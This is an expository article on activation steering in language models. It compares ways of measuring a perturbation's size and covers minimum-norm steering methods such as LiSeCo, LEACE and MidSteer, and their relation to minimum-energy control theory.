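# Is the smallest activation perturbation the right target when steering language model behavior?

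## What is activation steering, and how is the size of a perturbation measured?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. An engineer adds a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state, which shifts the text the model produces. For example, the model may flatter the user more or refuse fewer requests. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) described the version that much later work builds on, which could produce a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

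Anyone who steers a model has to decide how much to change its activations. Many methods aim for the smallest change that produces the desired behavior, but "smallest" has no meaning until one specifies what to measure and what to compare it with.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama 2 7B) and passes the vector through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

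In the usual design, described in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the model rescales the total to a standard length after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token.

The model applies the same rescaling, known as normalization, before every attention and feed-forward part. These parts therefore work from a standardized copy of the activation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes from this that what a layer computes depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length.

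### Adding a vector

Steering itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. The product αv is the perturbation, the change made to h. A negative α pushes the behavior the other way.

The vector v usually comes from contrasting examples. An early method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), runs the model on two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A single pair carries a good deal of noise, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds. Their contrastive activation addition starts from two-option questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers write out the question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior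 and once in the other letter, and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the mean difference:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two texts differ in one letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what they share. During generation, the method adds αv at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the effect was strongest around layer 13. With a sycophancy vector, the model praised a plan to eat only dessert at α = 2 and advised against it at α = −2. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the larger 13B model gave the answer matching the behavior an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. On the sycophancy questions, α = 1 lowered this probability from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Such failures are common enough to be the subject of a thesis, *Understanding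 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), and the effect also varies from one input to the next.

Finding a good layer and strength usually means trying many. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested 22 layers at 5 strengths each, or 110 runs per behavior. They then found that they could pick out good layers in advance by measuring how cleanly the two sets of example activations separate along v, which takes little compute. With this method, 15 runs recovered a median of 97% of the best available improvement, though they still had to try all five strengths at each layer they kept.

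### Length, and length compared with what

The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its Euclidean norm, which is Pythagoras's rule for length extended to many coordinates:

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

The vector (3, 4) has a norm, or length, of 5. We can learn almost nothing about a perturbation in a language model from its norm alone, because activations vary so much in size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered layers where the mean activation norm was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A perturbation of norm 35 would be as large as the mean activation in the Llama model, but only about 2% as large as the mean activation in the Qwen model.

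Norms also grow with depth inside a single model. When a layer adds its output u to the activation h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2h·u

The last term is negative only if u points partly against h. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that in a space of thousands of dimensions, a long run of updates is unlikely to point against the total consistently, so the total tends to lengthen. An update that would greatly change the direction of a short activation barely changes that of a long one.

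*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) gives mean activation norms at the first and last layers of seven open models. For three of them, the table compares these norms with a perturbation of length 10.

| Model | Norm at first layer | Norm at last layer | Length 10 as a share of the first | Length 10 as a share of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | about 14 times | 11% |
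| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 11% | 2.4% |

Suppose a perturbation of length 10 is at right angles to the activation in the Qwen model. At the first layer, where the activation has length 10.5, the sum has length √(10.5² + 10²) = 14.5, and the activation turns by 44 degrees. At the last layer, the same perturbation turns it by 0.4 degrees. Few people steer at either extreme, but the pattern also appears in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large fixed strengths reduced accuracy on exam questions when applied at early layers, but generally did less harm at later layers.

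Growth with depth comes from the common design, and engineers can remove it. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which is meant to keep its scale roughly constant. Norms also vary between tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has a different norm distribution from the other tokens. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids*, activation norms averaged 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the text the model wrote, so a push of 1,000 was much larger relative to the activations during writing than the prompt average suggested.

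The natural remedy is to state size as a ratio. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the perturbation by the average activation norm r at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push at every token to that token's activation norm. Judging whether a push scaled this way is large still requires a reference point. In one Qwen vision-language model, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) found activation norms of roughly 244 to 391 at the steered layers, while the mean differences between emotional and neutral examples had norms of 33 to 59, about a seventh as large. A push with η = 1 would have been about seven times the size of these differences, and *FearCaut-Qwen* rejected that scale because it was expected to produce degenerate text.

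### From the perturbed layer to the output

Two perturbations with the same η can have very different effects, because the remaining layers treat directions differently. The tool for describing this is the Jacobian, the matrix J of first derivatives that says how a small change δ in an activation alters a later one:

δ_later ≈ Jδ

For one layer, J is the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the layer adds to the residual stream, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) notes. The identity part carries the perturbation forward unchanged. *Chaos in reason* (2026) argues that this is how a perturbation can persist and eventually grow even though every layer normalizes its input. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the map from the steered layer to the last one. The formula is approximate because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the perturbation's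 length, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains.

Gain is the factor by which the later layers stretch or shrink a perturbation in a given direction:

gain(δ) = ‖Jδ‖ / ‖δ‖

If J triples the first coordinate and cuts the second to a tenth, a unit push along the first becomes a change of length 3, and a unit push along the second becomes a change of length 0.1. Real models also amplify some directions much more than others. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its final layer over 1,000 short prompts. Of the 2,304 independent directions at that layer, a small number accounted for most of the gain. Averaging can hide a direction that matters only in certain contexts, so a direction with low average gain may still have an effect.

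Gain measures change in the last activation, whereas users see words. For the change in next-token probabilities the standard measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). With p(t) as the probability of token t before steering and q(t) as its probability afterwards,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when steering changes nothing. If two tokens start at 50% each and steering moves them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02 with natural logarithms; at 90% and 10% it is 0.51. So a shift four times as large in percentage points scores 25 times as high.

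A steering vector can cause a large KL divergence without producing the intended behavior. Raj compared learned vectors with random ones in 109 steering settings across four models. Some random vectors had the same length as the learned vector. Raj rescaled others until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did, to within 10% in KL divergence. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while both kinds of random vector barely changed it. A perturbation therefore needs a suitable direction first, and it makes sense to look for the smallest one only among those that produce the wanted behavior.

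### Too weak and too strong

Size matters because steering fails at both ends. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out why in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. As α rises from zero, the probability of the target concept climbs along an S-shaped curve. The model's average prediction error rises too, and for small α it follows

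increase in error ≈ cα²

with a constant c that depends on the data and the steering vector. There is no term in α itself because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its error, where the ground is flat. The benefit near zero grows in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to its square, so halving a small push roughly halves the benefit and quarters the damage. This is about as good an argument for gentleness as the theory offers. Real models are not perfectly trained, but the team measured the error of several on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shape around zero.

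When α is very large, αv is much larger than h. Normalization then removes the length and leaves only the direction of v, whatever the prompt was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits converge to a fixed set in this limit. When they steered toward joy at α = 200, the likeliest next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

There is a usable range between the two failures, sometimes a wide one. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-1B on a commonsense test and a mathematics test. Gains were modest at the weakest settings and grew as α rose, but performance had declined by the time α reached 0.5. Less careful steering makes text less coherent. Across the many behaviors in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88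 for text from a model given instructions in its prompt instead.

To manage the trade-off, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on behavior, subject to a cap on lost accuracy over three benchmarks. With a cap of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. With a cap of five points, every case allowed some steering. The cap does not limit losses outside those benchmarks. At the three-point setting, accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was not among them, fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Error on Wikipedia text also rose, and it tended to rise more where η was larger (rank correlation 0.82).

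### What "smallest" can mean

Methods that look for a minimal perturbation reverse Raj's rule by fixing the effect and minimizing the size. The hope is that size is a good proxy for damage. But size can refer to at least five quantities, and a perturbation that is small by one measure may be large by another.

The most common measure of a perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, usually taken at one layer and one token. Length does not reflect how many coordinates change. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, moving every coordinate by 1/64 gives the same length as moving a single one by 1. A method that switches individual coordinates on and off therefore does not minimize length.

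The size of a perturbation can also be measured by the number of layers where a vector is added. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at many layers at once, on the reasoning that later layers would otherwise partly undo the change. Steering at one layer intervenes in fewer places but may need a longer vector there. The number of tokens matters too. Contrastive activation addition adds its vector at each token of the answer, so a vector of length 1 has a combined length of √400 = 20 over 400 tokens. Minimum-energy control, an engineering idea that some steering methods invoke, sums the squared inputs over the whole run, so it would count every addition.

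Finally, one can measure a perturbation by how much it changes the model's output, and look for the one with the lowest KL divergence on text that steering should not affect. That perturbation need not be short, because gain differs so much between directions.

Most methods measure a perturbation's size by its length, since length is easy to compute and often leads to a simple formula. But is the shortest perturbation that produces a wanted behavior the right one to use?

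## Which steering methods seek the smallest change, and why?

The simplest version of the problem involves one feature and one layer. Take a direction v of length 1, such as a steering vector divided by its own length. The dot product v·h says how far the activation h extends along v, and serves as a score for the feature. Suppose an engineer wants that score to equal a target β. The task is to find the shortest perturbation x for which

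v·(h + x) = β

Infinitely many perturbations satisfy this equation. Any of them splits into a part along v and a part y at right angles to it, so that x = av + y. The part along v changes the score by a, and y does not change it at all, so a has to equal β − v·h. By Pythagoras's rule the squared length of x is a² + ‖y‖², which is smallest when y is zero. The answer is

x = (β − v·h)v

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) state the local minimum-norm step as Theorem 4.1 of *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They use it to set targets for Activation-LQR, a steering method built on a feedback controller from engineering.

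The length of the smallest step depends on the input. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and let the target score be β = 5. The activation (1, 2) has a score of 2.2, so the smallest step that reaches the target is 2.8v = (1.68, 2.24), which has length 2.8. Changing only the second coordinate would take a step of length 3.5. The activation (4, 3) has a score of 4.8, so its step has length 0.2. The activation (5, 5) has a score of 7, so its step is −2v, which weakens the feature. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to all three activations. If that vector were 2.8v, their scores would be 5, 7.6 and 9.8.

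The theorem doesn't specify how to choose β. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues set β to the length of the mean difference between the two sets of examples, multiplied by a tunable constant λ. If the target is ambitious, even the smallest step that reaches it can be very large.

### Acting only when a probe requires it

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, replace the exact target with a limit. Their method, LiSeCo, relies on a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that estimates from the activation how likely the text is to be toxic. LiSeCo adds the shortest vector that brings this probability down to a chosen limit p. With a linear probe the probability is 1/(1 + eˢ), where s = w·h and w is a vector learned from labeled comments. Keeping it at or below p means keeping s at or above log(1/p − 1), so the step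 is

x = [log(1/p − 1) − w·h] w / ‖w‖²

if the activation is over the limit, and zero otherwise. The formula is the local minimum-norm step again, with a division by ‖w‖² because w need not have length 1. Suppose the probe is undecided, so that s = 0, and w has length 2. A limit of 10% then calls for a step of length 1.1, and a limit of 1% for one of 2.3.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applies the same formula to models that take images as well as text. *RAPTOR* (2026) looks for the smallest steering strength that brings a probe's probability to 0.9999. From a starting probability of 0.5, this requires moving the activation more than four times as far as a target of 0.9 would.

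Cheng and colleagues tested LiSeCo on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that had led the unsteered model to write something toxic. Stricter limits led to fewer toxic continuations, and at p = 0.01 Llama-3-8B did about as well as the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. But the formula's guarantee applies only to the probe's scores. According to a separate toxicity classifier, the share of toxic continuations was higher than p in two of the three models. The probe's scores correlated with that classifier's at 0.38 in Mistral, 0.20 in Llama and 0.06 in Pythia, so in Pythia the method was making the smallest change that satisfied a probe whose scores had almost no correlation with the classifier's.

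### Changing a whole set of activations

Other methods choose one transformation for an entire data set and minimize the average squared change. LEACE, which dates from 2023, erases a concept, so that no linear classifier can recover it from the activations better than by chance. Setting every activation to zero would achieve this and ruin the model. LEACE therefore looks for the matrix A and shift b that do the job with the least change:

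minimize E‖Ah + b − h‖² subject to Cov(Ah + b, z) = 0

Here E is the average over the data, z is the concept label (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), and Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. The solution rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling.

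To remove a concept by steering, engineers usually subtract the activation's component along the steering vector. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is equivalent to LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and although subtraction still removes the linear information about the concept, it changes the activations more than necessary.

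Erasing a concept can be the wrong goal. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text. They look for a transformation that moves only the activations of toxic text, so that their average equals that of harmless text. Among all affine maps (a matrix plus a shift) that do this, the one with the least squared change adds the difference between the two averages. Contrastive activation addition already used this difference, and the proof gives that practice a justification it had lacked.

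Steering differs from erasure in which groups it moves and how far. Suppose the labels are known and two equally large groups have averages (0, 0) and (4, 2). The least-change erasure in EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* moves each group halfway toward the other, so both averages become (2, 1). Steering moves the first group's average all the way to (4, 2) and leaves the second group where it was.

Matching the averages doesn't change the spread of each group, so a nonlinear classifier may still separate them. Singh and colleagues also derived the least-change map that matches both averages and covariances. It requires at least as much change as the plain shift, because it must meet an extra condition. They tested both maps on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and the gap between men and women in how often it identified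 their profession correctly (a smaller gap is fairer).

| Model | Gap: unsteered | Gap: averages matched | Gap: covariances matched too | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9%, 79.7%, 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6%, 67.0%, 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6%, 79.7%, 78.3% |

In two of the three models, the plain shift barely narrowed the gap, while the more demanding map narrowed it by about 40% and lowered accuracy by about a point. When GPT-2 large wrote text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the shift and to 9% with the more demanding map. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a larger model finds the text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the more demanding map, so the text became slightly less fluent. The two maps did about equally well on a third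 task, judging the sentiment of tweets in two dialects. Which change is smallest depends on the condition it has to meet, and here meeting the easier condition often left much of the problem in place.

MidSteer extends the approach to replacing one concept with another. Reversing the sign of the covariance between activations and label can do this, but it swaps the concepts in both directions. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this method to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, the images' match to "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3 for motorcycle requests. MidSteer constrains only the source concept, requiring the changed activations to covary with the "horse" label as the original ones did with the "motorcycle" label. It makes the smallest squared change that meets this condition, and the match for motorcycle requests stayed at 70.7.

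The team also used MidSteer to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. It lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left helpfulness unchanged, whereas ordinary steering at the same nominal strength raised toxicity slightly and damaged unrelated abilities. The theory supplied a good direction, but the team found the best strength by trying several. The result above used a strength of 5, which moves every activation five times as far as the theorem's minimal solution. At a strength of 3, the toxicity score was 0.309.

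### Does the answer depend on the norm?

Ordinary length treats all directions alike. A more general measure can weight them differently, so that moving the activation in one direction counts as a larger change than moving it equally far in another. LEACE's solution is supposed to be optimal for a broad class of such measures, which would be remarkable because nobody would need to know the right weights.

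The claim is correct for every squared norm of the form xᵀMx, where M is a matrix of prices that never makes a change cost less than nothing. EleutherAI gives the plainest explanation, for the version with known labels. If M simply prices each coordinate separately, the total cost is

m₁E(change in coordinate 1)² + m₂E(change in coordinate 2)² + …

Erasure requires each coordinate to have zero covariance with the label. Changing one coordinate doesn't affect what another must do, so the problem splits into one smaller problem per coordinate. Doubling the weight m₁ doubles the first problem's objective but doesn't change its solution. If M weights combinations of coordinates, a change of axes reduces the problem to this case. This argument covers many ways of measuring the size of a change, but not all of them, and counting how many coordinates change is one exception.

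The local minimum-norm step has no such property. It has to satisfy a single condition, on a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a shortfall in one coordinate can be made up in another. Prices then decide which one should move. In the earlier example, the activation (1, 2) needed its score to rise by 2.8, and the shortest step was (1.68, 2.24). If squared movement in the second coordinate costs four times as much, the cheapest step becomes (3.23, 1.08). The general formula is

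x = (β − v·h) M⁻¹v / (vᵀM⁻¹v)

which points along v for every h only if v happens to be a direction that M merely stretches. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build a steering method on this dependence. They price directions by how strongly ordinary activations use them, and recover a standard rotation method as the special case in which all prices are equal.

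As with LEACE, the smallest change for steering that matches group averages does not depend on how the coordinates are weighted. The average of each coordinate must move by a known amount. Adding the same vector to every activation achieves this with the smallest squared change under any weighting, because letting some activations move more than others would only add to the total. MidSteer's conditions also apply coordinate by coordinate, so the same reasoning covers it. This independence is less useful than it sounds, because the decision to move the average from one group's to the other's already fixes the direction and length of the average push. Minimizing the change therefore cannot remove any part of the difference between the groups' averages that is unrelated to the behavior.

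### Counting components

Some methods limit how many parts of the model they touch. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply existing activations by learned numbers instead of adding vectors to them:

h′ = (1 + α)h

The method learns one α for each token and location. With one location per layer, a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL needs 912 numbers, while a separate steering vector at each place would need 1,459,200. Training penalizes the sum of the α values' absolute values to push as many of them as possible toward zero. On two artificial tasks, including getting the model to name the right capital after a false statement about it, scaling worked about as well as steering vectors.

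A small α can still produce a large perturbation. With α = 0.1, an activation of length 1,000 moves by 100. Stoehr and colleagues wanted sparse interventions mainly because these show which parts of the model matter for a task. To prevent side effects, they rely on a separate term in the training objective, based on KL divergence.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AUSteer, a method that steers individual coordinates and changes at most 100 of them. In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, steering a single coordinate raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that steered the whole head reached 73.7%. That coordinate was the best of about 32 the team tried, which biases the comparison in its favor. But steering other coordinates made the model worse, so the head clearly contained both helpful and harmful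 ones.

AUSteer chooses coordinates in advance, selecting those that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, in good answers than in bad ones. With Gemma2-9B-it, its better variant averaged 84.0% over five reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 78.2% unsteered and 81.1% for contrastive activation addition, which changed 3,584 coordinates. When Feng and colleagues picked the coordinates at random, the average dropped to 79.1%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right coordinates, and changing only a few brought almost no benefit by itself. AUSteer scales each chosen coordinate by an amount that the team tuned, and does not minimize the length of the change.

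### The case for small perturbations

A minimum-norm rule gives a non-arbitrary way to choose among the many perturbations that reach a given score. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, those perturbations form a 4,095-dimensional space. The rule selects the smallest one, which takes little more than a dot product to compute. For a given direction, target and layer, this perturbation provably exists, is unique and can be computed this way, but the proof doesn't show that the direction, target and layer are good choices.

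Rules with a limit, such as LiSeCo's, have another advantage: they leave acceptable activations unchanged. This too follows from the formula, although what counts as acceptable depends on the probe. A fixed vector shifts the activation at every token, including those where the model was already behaving well. A rule with an exact target can also change acceptable activations, as the example of (5, 5) showed.

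Size also matters for comparing methods fairly, since a method may look better simply because it makes larger changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from English to Chinese, therefore compares two ways of finding a vector at similar sizes relative to the activation. This is a good reason to report the size of a perturbation, but a reason to minimize it only if larger perturbations do more harm.

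Most people who prefer small perturbations do so because they expect fewer side effects, and part of this can be proved. Let the unit vector u be the direction of some other feature. A perturbation x changes that feature's score by u·x, whose size is at most the length of x. A short perturbation therefore limits how much any linear feature's score can change, including features nobody has measured. The local minimum-norm step also leaves any feature at right angles to v unchanged at that layer.

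Even so, the shortest step is not always the least harmful. Suppose u is at 60 degrees to v. A minimum-norm step of length 2.8 moves the score along u by 1.4. A step tilted away from u can reach the same target without changing that score, and it is only 15% longer. If u represents something important, such as correct arithmetic, the longer step is better. The shortest step is the natural choice if the other features are equally important and spread evenly around v, or if nobody knows anything about them.

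Nguyen and colleagues argue that features are not spread evenly. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they found that accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as their weighted measure of disturbance rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This supports keeping disturbance low, but they do not measure disturbance by the length of the perturbation.

The idea that a small perturbation preserves text quality is an assumption. *RAPTOR* describes its objective as "a minimal perturbation (hence minimal disruption to generation)", while Cheng and colleagues more carefully call closeness to the original activations a proxy for text quality. Their results are encouraging, since LiSeCo's text read naturally while fixed vectors made from opposed prompts produced strings of repeated syllables. But the researchers rated the texts themselves, though without knowing which method had produced each one, and the two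 methods differed in direction and timing as well as size. Isolating the benefit of a small perturbation would require comparing it with larger ones that have the same effect on behavior.

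## Is a minimum-norm steering step the same as minimum-energy control?

The local minimum-norm step solves a problem at a single layer. Control engineers have long studied a larger version called minimum-energy control, which finds the sequence of inputs that brings a system to a target by a set time with the least total energy. A transformer changes an activation from layer to layer much as a physical system changes over time, so several steering methods have borrowed tools from control engineering. But the two problems have the same solution only under narrow conditions. Even in a two-layer model, one solution can use ten times as much energy as the other.

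### Layers as time steps

Let z(k) be the difference that steering has made to a token's activation by the time it enters layer k. In a linear model of the network,

z(k+1) = A(k)z(k) + u(k)

where A(k) is the Jacobian of layer k and u(k) is the vector that the engineer adds to that layer's output. Before the first push nothing has changed, so z(1) = 0. Skifstad and colleagues use a model of this form and steer the last token at every layer.

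Each push reaches the end of the network after passing through all the layers that follow it. With N layers, the final change is therefore

z(N+1) = Φ(1)u(1) + Φ(2)u(2) + … + Φ(N)u(N)

where Φ(k) is the product of the Jacobians of the layers after k. No layer follows the last push, so Φ(N) is the identity. Minimum-energy control looks for the pushes with the smallest total squared length, ‖u(1)‖² + … + ‖u(N)‖², that produce a chosen final change.

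Two layers and a single coordinate are enough to see what this involves. Suppose layer 2 doubles whatever change it receives, and the final score has to rise by 1. A push u₁ after layer 1 and a push u₂ after layer 2 raise the score by 2u₁ + u₂, so u₂ must equal 1 − 2u₁. The energy is then

u₁² + (1 − 2u₁)² = 5u₁² − 4u₁ + 1

which is lowest at u₁ = 0.4. The second push is 0.2 and the total energy is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. Pushing only after layer 1 would take a push of 0.5 and an energy of 0.25. Pushing only at the end would take a push of 1 and an energy of 1, because it makes no use of the doubling.

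Suppose a method requires the score to be up by 1 after each layer and takes the smallest step that achieves this. It pushes by 1 after layer 1. Layer 2 doubles that to 2, so the method must push by −1 to get back to the target. The energy is 2, ten times the minimum, although each step was the smallest that met the target at its layer.

### The price of reaching a state

The general solution follows from the same right-angle argument as the local step. Its pushes have the form u(k) = Φ(k)ᵀλ, with one vector λ for all layers. Any other pushes with the same final effect differ from these by amounts y(k) whose effects cancel, so Φ(1)y(1) + … + Φ(N)y(N) = 0. If we stack the u(k) into one long vector and the y(k) into another, their dot product is λ·(Φ(1)y(1) + … + Φ(N)y(N)) = 0. The two vectors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem any nonzero y adds to the energy.

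It remains to choose λ so that the pushes arrive at the wanted final change x. Substituting them into the sum gives Wλ = x, where

W = Φ(1)Φ(1)ᵀ + … + Φ(N)Φ(N)ᵀ

is the controllability Gramian. Hence λ = W⁻¹x, and

u(k) = Φ(k)ᵀW⁻¹x, with energy xᵀW⁻¹x

Umezu and Sato (2025), in *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems*, give the same result for continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum. They stress that being able to reach a state in principle is of little use if it takes an unrealistic amount of energy. The states reachable with one unit of energy form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that require little energy and short in those that require a lot.

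For example, suppose the activation has two coordinates, and layer 2 doubles the first and halves the second. The Gramian is then diagonal, with entries 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Raising the first coordinate by 1 takes 1/5 = 0.2 units of energy, as before, while raising the second by 1 takes 0.8. One unit of energy can move the activation 2.24 along the first coordinate or 1.12 along the second.

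An engineer with a few motors or valves may be unable to reach some states, and can check this with the Gramian. Steering avoids this problem when one can add an arbitrary vector after the last layer, since that can produce any final change x with energy ‖x‖². Access to earlier layers as well can only lower the minimum energy. Someone who steers only at one early layer does face the problem, because they can hardly produce changes in directions that later layers almost erase.

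### Aiming for a score

People who steer rarely have a complete final activation in mind. They want some score to rise, such as the score of one token relative to another. Let the score be c·z(N+1) for a fixed vector c, and let ρ be the wanted rise. The push u(k) contributes c·Φ(k)u(k), which equals q(k)·u(k) with

q(k) = Φ(k)ᵀc

This is the concept gradient, the direction at layer k along which the final score rises fastest. The cheapest pushes are

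u(k) = ρ q(k) / (‖q(1)‖² + … + ‖q(N)‖²)

and their energy is ρ² divided by the same sum, which equals cᵀWc. In the one-coordinate example the gradients are 2 and 1, so the pushes are 2/5 and 1/5.

Targeting a score instead of a full state can take less energy, because many final changes produce the same score. In the two-coordinate example, let the score be the sum of the coordinates. The shortest final change that raises it by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which takes 0.25 units of energy. A final change of (0.8, 0.2) raises the score by the same amount with 0.16 units, because it relies more on the coordinate that layer 2 amplifies. So a method that first picks the shortest final change and then finds the lowest-energy way to produce it uses 56% more energy than necessary in this example.

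Yaegashi, Sato and Ohki (2026), in *Controllability-Based Input Allocation in Quantum Systems*, derive the corresponding result for measurements on a quantum system, using a Gramian that covers only the chosen outputs. They compute this Gramian by working backward in time from each output, which avoids building the enormous matrix that links every state to every later one. In a neural network, this backward calculation is backpropagation, and one backward pass gives q for every layer.

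If the engineer pushes at only one layer, the sum in the formula has a single term:

u = ρ q / ‖q‖²

This is the downstream minimum-norm step, the local minimum-norm step with the concept gradient in place of the steering direction. Here minimum norm and minimum energy coincide, which requires a single push, a target that is a linear score at the end of the network, and Euclidean length as the measure of the push's size. A local step along v meets the last two conditions only if v is parallel to q, as it always is when the steered layer is the last one and v is the direction of the score.

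Elsewhere the two directions can differ even if the feature never changes direction. Suppose the later layers triple the first coordinate and cut the second to a tenth, and the feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) both at the steered layer and at the end. The concept gradient is then (1.8, 0.08). The smallest push that raises the final score by 1 is (0.55, 0.02), which has length 0.56, while a push along the feature direction needs length 0.87. In general, the push along the feature direction is longer by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and q, so an angle of 60 degrees doubles the length.

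A probe at the steered layer would make the more efficient push look weaker. The shorter push raises the feature's score at that layer by 0.35 and the longer one raises it by 0.87, although both have the same effect at the end.

### Choosing the smallest input at every moment

Control theory has its own version of the local rule. Freeman and Kokotović developed it in the 1990s under the name pointwise minimum-norm control. It requires a function V of the state x that is positive everywhere except at the target and that some available input can always reduce. Engineers call this a control Lyapunov function, and it works rather like a measure of distance to the target. For a system that moves at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, Primbs (1999), in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, writes the problem as

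minimize ‖u‖² subject to ∇V·(f + gu) ≤ −σ(x)

where σ(x) is the rate at which V has to fall. The condition is linear in u, so the solution has the same form as LiSeCo's, with no input while V is falling fast enough.

Pointwise minimum-norm control differs from optimal control in how much of the future enters the calculation. *A Receding Horizon Generalization of Pointwise Min-Norm Controllers* (Primbs, Nevistić and Doyle, 2000) studies a controller that minimizes cost over the next T seconds, applies the start of the resulting plan, then recalculates. As T shrinks to zero, the input can no longer affect the state in the time available, so the only cost left to reduce is the size of the input. The controller then becomes a pointwise minimum-norm controller. As T grows without limit, it approaches the optimal controller for the whole future.

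A pointwise minimum-norm controller ignores the future, which can make its total cost much higher than the optimum. One of Primbs's examples is an oscillator whose cost adds up the squared velocity and the squared input over time. From one starting point, the minimum-norm controller accumulated a cost of 258, while the optimal controller accumulated 31.7. The gap came from the choice of V. This particular controller would have been optimal if the contours of V had the same shape as those of the true remaining cost, and Primbs notes that a better V is not hard to find in such a simple case.

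The two-layer example can be fixed the same way. Targets of 1 and 1 led to an energy of 2. With targets of 0.4 and then 1, the local rule produces pushes of 0.4 and 0.2, which is the minimum-energy solution. With more coordinates, the directions at each layer would also have to be right. So a series of local steps can be optimal, but only if the person who sets the targets already knows the optimal path or happens to guess it.

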